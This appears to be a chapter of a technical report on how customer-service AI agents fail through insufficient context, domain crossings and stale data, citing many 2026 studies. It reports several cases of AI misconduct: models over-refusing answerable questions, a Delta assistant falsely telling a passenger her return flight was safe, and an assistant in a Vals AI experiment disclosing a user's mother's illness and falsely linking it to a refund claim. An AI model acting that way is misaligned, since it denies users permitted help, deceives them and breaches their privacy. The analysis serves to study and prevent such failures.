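Joren's group automated the test by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. On 115 difficult pairs of question and context, its labels matched the human annotators' labels 93% of the time. The group then used it to sort the questions in three standard collections and examined how models behaved on each kind.

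When the retrieved context was insufficient, the models, which date from 2024, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Adding retrieved text made them less likely to abstain overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. These figures are dated, but the pattern started a line of research.

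The models were nevertheless right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, because they remembered the answer from training, filled in a missing link or guessed well. Refusing every such question would throw those answers away. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's yes-or-no label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and fitted a logistic regression to predict wrong answers:

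P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient)).

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the weights a, b and c come from past examples. The system answers only when the predicted risk is below a threshold the operator chooses. With a stricter threshold, it answers less often, but a larger share of its answers are correct. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, adding the "sufficient" label raised the share of correct answers by up to about 10%, but it gave no improvement for one combination of model and question set.

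This trade-off is more acceptable for trivia than for banking. A correct guess at an airline's refund rule doesn't make the refund safe, and in τ-Banking, such guesses about one company's private rules rarely succeeded. An operator has good reason to block write actions when the retrieved context is insufficient, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Tests on newer models

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered from the documents. All 12 models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best models.

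In other tests, an instruction was very effective at preventing unsupported claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested models on three-part questions, with material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say where it ran out cut these rates to zero and 6%. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model a similar instruction and three true but irrelevant passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer unaided.

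The kind of gap probably explains much of the disagreement. A passage on another subject clearly doesn't answer the question. Chen's group used near misses, which are harder to spot because they name the right people and places but lack the fact itself. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) supports this explanation. Most of the models it tested abstained when a passage was incomplete, but they often invented an answer when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to fit. A bank with many similarly worded product pages will produce a lot of near misses, so an operator shouldn't rely on the instruction alone.

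An agent can also fail by being too cautious. In pilot runs described in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals when the retrieved text contained the answer. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports that a model given a fixed set of documents ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions and did worse than with no documents. The developers responded by letting the system search again and check what it had found. This is also the better course for a customer-service agent whose first search returns too little.

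### A refund rule without its exception

Suppose an airline's cancellations page promises a full refund to anyone who cancels within 24 hours of booking, but a separate page for group organisers says that tickets bought under a group contract are non-refundable. A customer writes, "I booked this morning and need to cancel. Can I have my money back?" The search returns the cancellations page and some pages on how long refunds take, but not the group page. The booking record shows a purchase that morning and a contract code, which the agent can't interpret without the group page. The agent issues a refund that the airline didn't owe.

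The relevance score could not have warned it. Embedding search typically scores a page by the cosine of the angle between the query's list of numbers, q, and the page's, d:

score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

Suppose the cancellations page scores 0.91. If the airline deletes the group page or writes ten more pages of exceptions, the score stays the same because the formula doesn't take other pages into account. A high score means that the page is about cancelling, but doesn't indicate what else applies. The list of results doesn't show that anything is missing either, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, this kind of search always returns the number of passages requested, even when the answer isn't in the collection.

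A sufficiency check looks at the results together and catches many omissions. Chen's group built one, RINSE, that adds three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies the passages as sufficient when given all of them together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. A frontier model scored 78.4% on the same comparison. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds, so an operator could run it before every reply.

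In one of their illustrations, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The passages name the director and mention an award in 2019 but give no date of birth, so the missing fact can be identified from the question itself. The airline's check would work the same way if the booking record lacked the time of purchase, because the 24-hour rule can't be applied without it.

Nothing in the retrieved text shows that an exception is missing. The rule promises a refund within 24 hours of booking, the customer booked this morning, and "yes" is a plausible answer given that context. The context is therefore sufficient by Joren's definition, and a rater would be correct to pass it. The check could catch the omission only if the retrieved page hinted at the exception, for example by promising refunds on "most tickets".

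Even when the retrieved material hints at exceptions, the agent may drop the hint. For example, one statement about an English test changed from "Most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". After Mohammadi told the models to stay within the material, most of the remaining errors were of this kind. A stricter judging model found such unsupported additions in 17% to 19% of the parts that the material did cover.

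A sufficiency check can detect missing information only if the question or the retrieved text points to it. The check also doesn't verify that the text is true or still in force, because sufficiency is defined only by what the text supports.

The airline can expose more gaps by having its software ask the rater whether the context establishes each precondition of a refund, including whether the ticket belongs to a group contract. The same context would fail this check because nothing in it explains the contract code. However, somebody has to write the list of preconditions and keep it complete, and the rater could err on each item. At 93% accuracy, with independent errors, it would judge four preconditions all correctly only about 75% of the time. An easier measure is to print the exception directly beneath the rule, so that a search that finds one also finds the other, provided the software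 doesn't split the page between them.

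## What goes wrong when the conversation crosses from one domain to another?

A customer who asks a travel assistant for a hotel often then asks for a train. Each service is a domain with its own tools, records and rules, and a domain crossing is a move between domains within a conversation. An agent can fail at a crossing by applying the hotel's rules or dates to the train, even if every search returns the complete rules.

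### Domain crossing and deployment shift

Deployment shift, in which the conversations in an operator's tests differ from those the agent handles in use, is a separate problem from domain crossing. A crossing happens inside one conversation, and the operator can include as many crossings in its tests as it likes. A shift can happen even if no customer changes the subject, for example when a bank tests its card agent on tidy requests and real customers write in fragments.

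Tests with the clem:todd framework (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) show a shift of this kind. One language model makes restaurant, hotel and train bookings, and another plays the customer. When a very small model played the customer, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B completed fewer tasks, while one using Qwen2.5 32B coped better with incoherent messages. Both are older models. The agent's tools and rules stayed the same, so the drop in completed tasks came from the change of customer.

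If an operator tests only single-domain conversations, every switch between domains in real use is also a deployment shift, because the tests contained nothing like it. The error rate from those tests is then a poor guide to errors in conversations that cross domains, and any statistical guarantee based on that rate is weaker too.

### Loading the wrong tools and policy

An assistant that covers many services can keep its context short by loading only the tools and rules that seem relevant. In *T1-BENCH*, Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) test such agents on a simulated service with 76 tools across 11 domains, from flights and hotels to kayak rental. Before the agent acts, a classification step identifies the conversation's domains, and the software retrieves their tools and policies.

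A mistake at this step affects everything after it. A customer who has booked two hotel rooms and two train tickets for Saturday might send several messages about breakfast and parking, then write, "My sister can't come any more, so please cancel her ticket and keep the rest." If the classifier chooses the hotel domain because the recent messages were about the hotel, the agent has a tool for cancelling rooms but none for cancelling tickets. It may say that it can't help, or it may cancel the sister's room and reply, "I've cancelled your sister's booking." The customer could easily think the ticket was cancelled.

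Some requests belong to two domains at once. If a travel customer writes, "Move everything back a day," an agent whose classifier must choose a single domain changes only part of the trip. Loading the tools for several domains when a request is unclear avoids this, but gives the agent more tools to choose from.

Winata and colleagues think the number of tools explains much of the difficulty. Food and dining has 15, more than any other domain, and no model completed more than 4% of its tasks on all three attempts. The best models reached 88% for bars, which have only five tools. But the number of tools can't be the whole explanation, because cruises also have five and the best score there was 28%.

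### Carrying over a date

A customer books a hotel in York for Friday and Saturday nights, then writes, "Now I need a train home." The train should leave on Sunday, but the customer typed only Friday's date, and the agent uses it to book the train. The booking software accepts the call because the date is valid and in the right format.

The agent needs the city and the check-out date from the hotel booking to book the right train, so forgetting the hotel would not solve this. It has to keep some facts and adjust others. For example, the room may be for two adults and a small child, but they need only two train tickets if the train company lets small children travel without one.

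Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, tested a simpler version of this skill. They joined unrelated conversations end to end, so that the subject changed abruptly at known points. At each user message, ten models had to decide whether the user had changed the subject and list any earlier messages that still mattered. Right after a join, the correct list is empty. The over-carry rate is the share of joins where the model listed something anyway:

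over-carry rate = joins with a non-empty list / all joins.

The table shows this rate for six of the models, along with their F1 scores for detecting changes of subject. F1 combines the share of real changes that the model found with the share of its reported changes that were real, and a perfect score is 1. One set of conversations came from TopiOCQA, the question-answering collection used in the search tests above, and the other from MSC, a collection of personal chats.

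| Model | Detection, TopiOCQA | Over-carry, TopiOCQA | Detection, MSC | Over-carry, MSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.4% | 0.71 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 44.6% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88.2% | 0.55 | 94.5% |

On the personal chats, GPT-4o mini had the best detection score in the table, yet it listed earlier messages as relevant after every join. A model can therefore detect that the subject has changed and still carry old details forward. These chats may be harder because two unrelated people can both talk about their jobs or pets, which makes an earlier message look relevant when it isn't.

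Adding a phrase that signalled the change of subject helped. On the chats, o3's detection score rose from 0.76 to 0.86 and its over-carry rate fell from 31% to 18%. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in the conversation, so a change near the end of a long one may need extra care.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because even the newest models tested, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are more than a year old. The models also took no actions, and the test rewards ignoring everything said earlier when the subject changes, which would be wrong for the customer in York.

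### Applying a rule from another domain

Rules can carry over in the same way as dates. Suppose the York hotel allows free cancellation until 6 pm on the day before arrival. Before buying a train ticket, the customer asks, "And if I change my mind about the train?" The agent replies that cancellation is free until 6 pm the day before, although the ticket is non-refundable.

The agent probably didn't search for the train company's rules because its context already contained a cancellation rule that seemed to answer the question. If the customer buys the ticket because of the agent's reply, that reply is an unsafe action, much like the Air Canada chatbot's promise of a refund. The agent hasn't called a booking tool at that point, so a check on tool calls would not catch the mistake.

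### Breaking a booking in another domain

An agent can follow all the rules of one domain and still cause harm in another. Suppose a customer has a Friday flight and a hotel room booked from Friday night, and asks to move the flight to Saturday. The agent checks the fare rules, takes the payment and changes the flight. But the hotel cancels the whole stay if a guest doesn't arrive on the first night, so the customer arrives on Saturday without a room.

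The airline's policy doesn't mention the hotel, and the request gives the agent no obvious reason to load the hotel's policy. The τ-Banking customer who closes a savings account before opening a business account has a similar problem, but one bank's documents contain both of those rules. A travel assistant has to connect the rules of companies that may know nothing about each other.

Even two flights with one airline can depend on each other in ways the passenger doesn't see. *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, a post on the airline blog View from the Wing, gives a passenger's account from August 2026. She asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles but keep the return. It told her the return was still booked, but the refund record she posted showed Delta had cancelled both flights and returned all 32,400 miles. She said Delta was charging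 almost twice as much for a new flight home.

The blog suggests that both flights were on one ticket, which Delta would have had to reissue to remove only the outbound flight. This is a guess, and the case involves no domain crossing. The case still shows why an agent should reread a booking after changing it. Rereading wouldn't have saved the return flight, but it could have prevented the false assurance and let the passenger start fixing the problem sooner.

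### Passing on private information

A customer tells a travel assistant, "I need a wheelchair at the airport because I'm recovering from a hip operation." Later the customer adds, "Please ask the hotel for a late check-out, at two." The agent writes to the hotel that the guest is recovering from a hip operation and would like to leave at two. The medical detail is true and might persuade the hotel, but the customer gave it so that the airline could arrange a wheelchair, and the hotel needed only the check-out time.

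A more serious disclosure occurred in an experiment described in Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026). The company, which tests AI models, gave six personal assistants the same impossible job. A user was a week late to claim a £350 refund on a cancelled train from London to Glasgow. She told her assistant to "try everything possible" and was then unavailable. The assistants could read the live web and her emails, but the software intercepted everything they sent before it reached any real organisation, and a language model wrote the replies.

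The inbox included an email from the user's mother, who was unwell and wanted a visit. Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, told the train company, the ticket seller, the bank and two ombudsmen about the mother's illness, and falsely claimed that it explained the late refund request. Sending an email is a write action, and nothing in the user's instruction showed that her mother had agreed to share this information. A rule against false statements would not have prevented the disclosure, because the agent could have mentioned the illness without inventing a connection to the claim.

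The same inbox held a thread with the user's doctor in which the user asked to keep her migraine between herself and the clinical team. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* calls the mother's email confidential, but Vals AI calls it private and mentions a request for confidentiality only in the doctor's thread. People often expect privacy without asking for it, and software that protected only messages with such a request would probably have missed the mother's email.

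As TechRadar points out, each model ran only once, so the experiment can't show how often Fable would do this or whether it is more likely to than the other five. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), adds that the runs varied in length and that automatic prompts to continue may have made the assistants more persistent. The assistants also worked for a user, not for a bank or an airline. Still, the case shows that a capable 2026 model can use a family matter from one message as an argument in a commercial dispute.

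### How much harder are tasks that span several domains?

The most direct evidence comes from T1-Bench, which has 275 single-domain tasks and 250 tasks across 14 combinations of domains. Winata and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each task. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weights model from Google, had the highest overall pass^3 (the chance of succeeding on all three attempts), at 41.14%.

The table gives pass^3 as a percentage for six of the models. The multi-domain figures follow from the overall scores, the single-domain scores and the number of tasks.

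| Model | Single-domain tasks | Multi-domain tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9 | 39.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 42.5 | 32.4 | 37.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 28.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 36.4 | 21.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5 | 10.4 | 21.0 |

All 12 models did worse on multi-domain tasks, but by very different amounts. The best model lost less than four points, while GPT-5.4 lost about two thirds of its score. These results aren't a fair ranking of the models, partly because GPT-5.4 ran on a low reasoning setting and GPT-OSS on a high one.

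GPT-5.4's scores also show how a deployment shift can change the results. If s is the share of single-domain tasks, the expected score is

30.5s + 10.4(1 − s).

The same agent would score about 28% if 90% of the tasks were single-domain, and about 12% if only 10% were. An operator therefore needs to know how often its own customers cross domains before it can use an average like this.

The multi-domain tasks contain different requests from the single-domain ones, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of crossing domains. Food and dining, the domain that the models nearly always fail, appears in 110 of the 250 multi-domain tasks but only 25 of the 275 single-domain ones, which exaggerates the effect. Other differences seem to hide it. If each multi-domain task combined two requests as hard as the single-domain ones, and success on each were independent, Gemma 4 31B would complete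 about 18% of them (0.429 × 0.429). It completed 39%, so the individual requests are probably easier. A better experiment would give an agent the same two requests in one conversation and in two separate ones.

Every model scored zero on tasks spanning eight or eleven domains. There are only five tasks of each size, and Winata and colleagues made them abstract so that the agent has to work out what the customer wants. The tasks are also very long. GPT-5.4 nano averaged 50 turns, the maximum allowed, on the eleven-domain tasks. The zeros may reflect vague requests and long conversations as much as the number of domains.

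The scoring is also strict, because an agent passes only if it makes every tool call in a reference solution, with the same arguments and outputs. If two hotels fit a customer's request for a quiet one near the museum, an agent that books the one not in the reference solution fails. This probably affects vague tasks most. But extra calls aren't penalized, so an agent that makes all the right bookings and then hires a car the customer didn't want can still pass.

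GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B usually chose the right tool but had more trouble with the values, according to their partial scores. Across all tasks, GPT-5.4 made 91% of the expected tool calls, supplied 82% of the expected arguments and reproduced 69% of the expected outputs. Gemma 4 31B scored 96%, 90% and 83%. This pattern is consistent with carry-over errors, but the averages include single-domain tasks and don't show where a wrong value came from.

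Helpfulness ratings were much higher than pass rates. A second language model rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, though it passed only about a third of the tasks on all three attempts. The strict scoring may explain part of this gap. But people's ratings agreed only moderately with the second model's, and an operator that relies on such ratings could easily miss a wrong booking.

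The simulated customers in T1-Bench never ask for anything the tools can't do. Real customers will ask a hotel assistant about visas or travel insurance, and the benchmark can't show whether an agent would recognise that it has no rules for those questions.

### Keeping the domains apart

Little direct evidence shows which remedies work. Sinha and colleagues suggest handling the change of subject in a separate stage and adding checks while the model runs, but leave both to future work. The argument for each remedy below is therefore based mainly on which of the errors above it could prevent.

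One option is to keep a separate record for each domain of the values the agent has established there. When the York customer asks for a train, the train record starts with an empty date, even though the hotel record has two. The booking tool accepts only values from the train record, so the agent must fill in the date deliberately and note where it came from. Software can easily flag an entry such as "Friday, copied from hotel check-in". The agent can still enter the wrong day, but the mistake becomes visible before the purchase. T1-Bench agents keep the conversation and earlier tool results in a shared memory, so their scores don't show how much separate records would help.

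Reloading the policy at each crossing addresses the misapplied cancellation rule. Software that relies on a model to notice crossings will miss some, so the name of the tool is a more dependable trigger. Whenever the agent proposes a call to a train tool, the software can add the train company's policy to the context and have the agent reconsider before the call goes through. This would not help when the agent only answers a question about refunds, so the operator could also require a fresh search before any statement about fees or cancellation. Labelling each rule with its company and service is safer than removing the old policy completely, because a change to a flight may depend on the hotel's rules.

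Confirming carried-over values takes little effort. "Shall I book the train home for Friday, the day you arrive?" gives the customer a good chance to spot a wrong date, whereas "Shall I go ahead?" does not. The agent needs to confirm only before write actions, since a search with the wrong date does no harm if somebody notices before the booking. But customers can't catch errors that depend on facts they don't know. For example, few people know that their hotel will cancel the whole stay if they arrive a day late.

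The most thorough way to separate domains is to give each one its own agent, with a handover between them. Chalamalasetti and colleagues mention an earlier system, DARD, in which a central model coordinates a separate model for each domain. Their own modular systems divide the work by function, with separate steps for identifying the request, extracting values and writing the reply. The software validates each step's output before passing it on. A handover between domains could use the same kind of check. A form with fixed fields for the city, dates and number of travellers would let the hotel agent do its work without receiving information about the hip operation.

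A short form can also leave out something important. If it has no field for wheelchair access, the hotel agent may book a room that can only be reached by stairs. Separate agents also make it harder to see that changing the flight could disrupt the hotel booking, because neither agent has both sets of rules. The coordinating software would need its own list of dependencies between bookings, so that it checks every later booking when an arrival date changes, for example. Operators can reinforce the separation by restricting which tools each agent may call.

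For a personal assistant like those in the Vals AI experiment, the separation would have to start with the inbox. An agent that could read only travel emails could not have disclosed the illness. But the software would first have to sort the emails, and it might well classify a mother's request for a visit as travel.

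## What goes wrong when the information has gone out of date?

An agent can load the right domain's rules, find every relevant page and still act wrongly because one of those pages is out of date. Context is stale when it contains a statement that was true when it was recorded but no longer is. A sufficiency check can't detect this, because the old statement still answers the question. Stale statements come from the document store, tool results kept in the conversation and stored memories about the user.

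### Old pages in the document store

Amazon's shopping website had several outages in early March 2026. Amazon said that one happened partly because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It blamed its systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and said that none of the outages involved AI-written code.

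Press reports give AI a larger role. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays accounts from the Financial Times and CNBC of four severe incidents at Amazon in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages. A senior vice-president also wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

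Neither account identifies the wiki page or the outage it contributed to, so we can't tell whether the page played any part in the six-hour failure. In both accounts, the AI tool only gave advice and a person took the action. The engineer could have questioned the advice and evidently didn't, so a person in the loop may not catch advice that is plausible but out of date. An agent with its own write access could have made the change without anyone reviewing it first.

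If the only page on a subject is old, a better search can't help, and somebody has to correct the page. A different problem arises when the store holds both the old version and the new one, because a search index that covers a whole storage system can return archived versions alongside published ones (*ContextNest*, 2026).

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search ranks an outdated version of a fact first. Its questions asked for the current value of Wikidata facts that had changed over time, such as the team a cyclist rides for. The outdated and current versions both name the cyclist, so they match the question about equally well. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, and keyword search did so for 59%.

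Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of the questions, up from 46.4% with embedding search alone. But the old version usually stayed in the top five, and one of the two language models that answered from those five results did worse than it had with the unsorted ones.

Overwriting the old version removes it from the results, but the software first has to recognise that two statements describe the same fact. When every statement used the full name, matching exact names led the search to rank the current version first for 97.2% of the questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. A bank can avoid this problem with its policy pages by giving each one a permanent identifier and keeping only the current version in the search index. Notes about customers are harder to match because they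 are in the customers' own words.

### Tool results kept in the conversation

A tool result usually stays in the context even if the record later changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that reads an online shop's settings and finds that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent answers that shipping isn't free.

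They define a stale observation as follows:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⟺ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R).

Here oᵢ is what the agent read from source R at step i, Cⱼ is the agent's context at a later step j, and readⱼ(R) is what the agent would get if it read R again at step j. An observation is stale if it is still in the context but no longer matches its source. Any difference between the two readings counts, so a new comment in the shop's settings file would make the earlier reading stale even if the threshold stayed the same.

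Liu and colleagues built a program called Concord that records the source of each tool result. When a source changes, Concord finds the results that depended on it. If the change is small, it corrects the text directly in the context. For larger changes, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to reread the source.

Concord was tested on 40 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents. In this patch-and-restore test, the software replaced a true sentence in the files with a false one, then put the true sentence back as soon as the agent had read the false one. It counted as a recovery if the agent's final answer matched the restored files. The table gives the number of recoveries out of 40.

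| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Notice that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Comparison of the old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions when no file changed, so the failures came from the change rather than the difficulty of the questions. The uncorrected agents may have done better in this test than they would in a bank, because HotpotQA's questions cover facts on Wikipedia, which a model may have learned in training.

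A notice helped only if the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after a notice, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Comparing the old and new text worked better because the agent couldn't answer until it had looked at the change. But the comparison took extra steps, and Concord used 46% fewer tokens.

Concord's perfect score comes from 40 constructed tasks with local files, each of which ended in an answer, not a write action. The prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool, which the test always used. It also doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn. If the shop's agent had written "this order doesn't qualify" in its plan, Concord would update the threshold in the context but leave the plan unchanged.

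When software can't monitor a source for changes, the agent has to judge from the elapsed time whether to check it again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models' judgements with people's in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They wrote conversations in which a tool had already returned the relevant information, then varied the delay before the user's last message. People decided whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. Random guessing would score 50%.

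Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. Timestamps on every message helped only a little, and no model exceeded 65%. The timestamps made most models call tools more often in general, including when people thought it unnecessary. A one-line reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect, though detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also greatly improved small models by training them further on such cases, which suggests that models can learn this skill.

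### Memories of the user

An agent's memories can stay in use for years. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends storing a date with each one, trusting what the user said over what the agent inferred, flagging contradictions and regularly clearing out old entries.

Contradictions are easiest to flag when they are explicit, as when a user writes, "I no longer live in Seattle." In an implicit conflict, the user only mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests implicit conflicts in 400 scenarios, with conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

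In half of the scenarios, the new message concerns the same fact as the old memory, as in the move to Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant has to realise that cycling is out for now. Each scenario has three probes:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
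- a request with a false premise, such as a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an everyday request, such as a commuting plan for this week

The table shows the percentage of correct responses for some of the systems, averaged over the two kinds of scenario. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that both run on GPT-4o mini, which is older and smaller than the other models in the table.

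| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the best of any existing system. It often recognised that a memory was out of date when asked directly, but went along with the same memory when the user's request took it for granted, as a customer's might in "Send it to my usual address". It also did worse when the change affected a different fact, with its score on direct questions falling from 92% to 69%.

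LightMem often retrieved an update but failed to act on it. Its search returned the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions and false-premise requests, and for 67.8% of the everyday requests. Even when it had the new information, it failed on 56% of the direct questions, 99% of the false-premise requests and 79% of the everyday requests. Much of the problem began when LightMem saved the new message. It recalled the old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update, so it usually kept both versions.

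Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to check for outdated memories when a message arrives. It looks for memories that the message might affect and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the current value as unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, but most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On everyday requests, which are closest to a service agent's normal work, CUPMem scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

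Some implicit conflicts are also ambiguous. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland mentions a bark scorpion in a boot and relentless dry heat, and the assistant is meant to infer that the user has moved away, but the user might be on holiday. An agent about to post a replacement card should respond to a hint like this by confirming the address, not changing it.

### Why a model picks the old value

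A model can answer with an outdated value even when the current one is also in its context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a series of updates to one item and asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weights model, got 333 of these questions wrong, and in 331 of them it answered with an earlier value of the same item. It was almost always right on equally long texts without repeated updates, so length alone did not cause the errors.

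The model also still held the new value internally. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state while the model answered a set of questions about users' preferences. When the model gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%, compared with no more than about 6% in a control with shuffled labels.

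The researchers trace the error to attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of its context than others. In their simplified mathematical model, the current value has an attention score s_c and the k old values have scores s₁ to s_k. The odds of choosing the current value over any of the old ones are

e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(s_k/T)),

where T is a constant that controls how much differences in score matter. If a customer has had four earlier addresses and all five score equally, the odds are 1 to 4 and the model picks the current address only a fifth of the time. Each further old address lowers the odds, even if the current one keeps its score.

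Real models are far more complicated, but the measurements fit this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was about 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it succeeded. Shifting attention towards the current value raised accuracy from 42% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 38% to 69% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Most operators can't adjust a model's attention, but they can repeat the current value just before the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B to 88% and Llama 3.1 8B to 65%. It requires software that already has a record of which value is current, which a bank has for addresses in its database but not for remarks in a chat. Moving a mention of an old value closer to the question increased Qwen's rate of old answers from 15% to 37%, even though the text clearly labelled the value as historical. GPT-4o made no such errors in that test.

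Stronger models can handle many more updates but still fail when the history is complicated. Given logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between slots in a warehouse, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, and 9 of its other attempts reached the length limit before producing an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they were given the final state. Working through a long chain of moves is harder than choosing between two addresses, so these results don't show that such models confuse addresses. They do suggest giving an agent the current record instead of the history that produced it.

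### The gap between checking a fact and using it

Information that was correct when the agent read it can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose a customer wants to close a credit card account. The agent checks for pending disputes, finds none and asks the customer to confirm. Meanwhile, the customer's husband, who shares the account, uses the bank's app to dispute a payment. The customer confirms and the agent closes the account, although the bank's rules don't allow this while a dispute is pending.

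An agent may check something in one step and rely on it in a later one, when other people or programs may have changed it. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to language-model agents. A combination of reworded prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tool calls cut the share of runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8%, according to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

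A simple formula gives a sense of the risk. If a record changes at random, at an average rate of λ times an hour, the probability that it has changed within t hours of the agent's reading is

P(changed) = 1 − e^(−λt).

If a record changes once every ten hours on average (λ = 0.1 per hour), a 30-minute-old reading has λt = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability that it is stale is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%. For a three-minute-old reading, the probability is about 0.5%. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent would have to act within six minutes of reading the record.

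The formula assumes that changes are independent and equally likely at any moment, but an account changes more often when something is wrong with it. A customer who has lost a wallet may be using the app and phoning a branch while chatting with the agent. A bank should therefore estimate λ from accounts during live conversations. An average over all accounts and hours would be far too low. But many changes don't matter. For example, a new marketing preference doesn't affect whether the customer may close the account.

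### Sending a version number with the write

The database can close the gap by checking the record at the moment it makes the change. Each record has a version number that goes up by one with every edit. Suppose the account is at version 17 when the agent reads it. The software keeps that number and sends it with the request to close the account:

UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 5521 AND version = 17

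If the husband's dispute has raised the version to 18, no record matches both conditions and the database changes nothing. The software detects that no record was updated, and the agent can reread the account. Because the database checks and changes the record in a single operation, no other edit can happen in between. Web services offer the same protection through the If-Match header, and Amazon's DynamoDB through conditional writes.

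Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested version checks on a real database with 16 computer administration operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They made changes just before the write, the worst possible moment. Without any check, 45.5% of the scripted writes were unsafe, compared with none when a version check was used.

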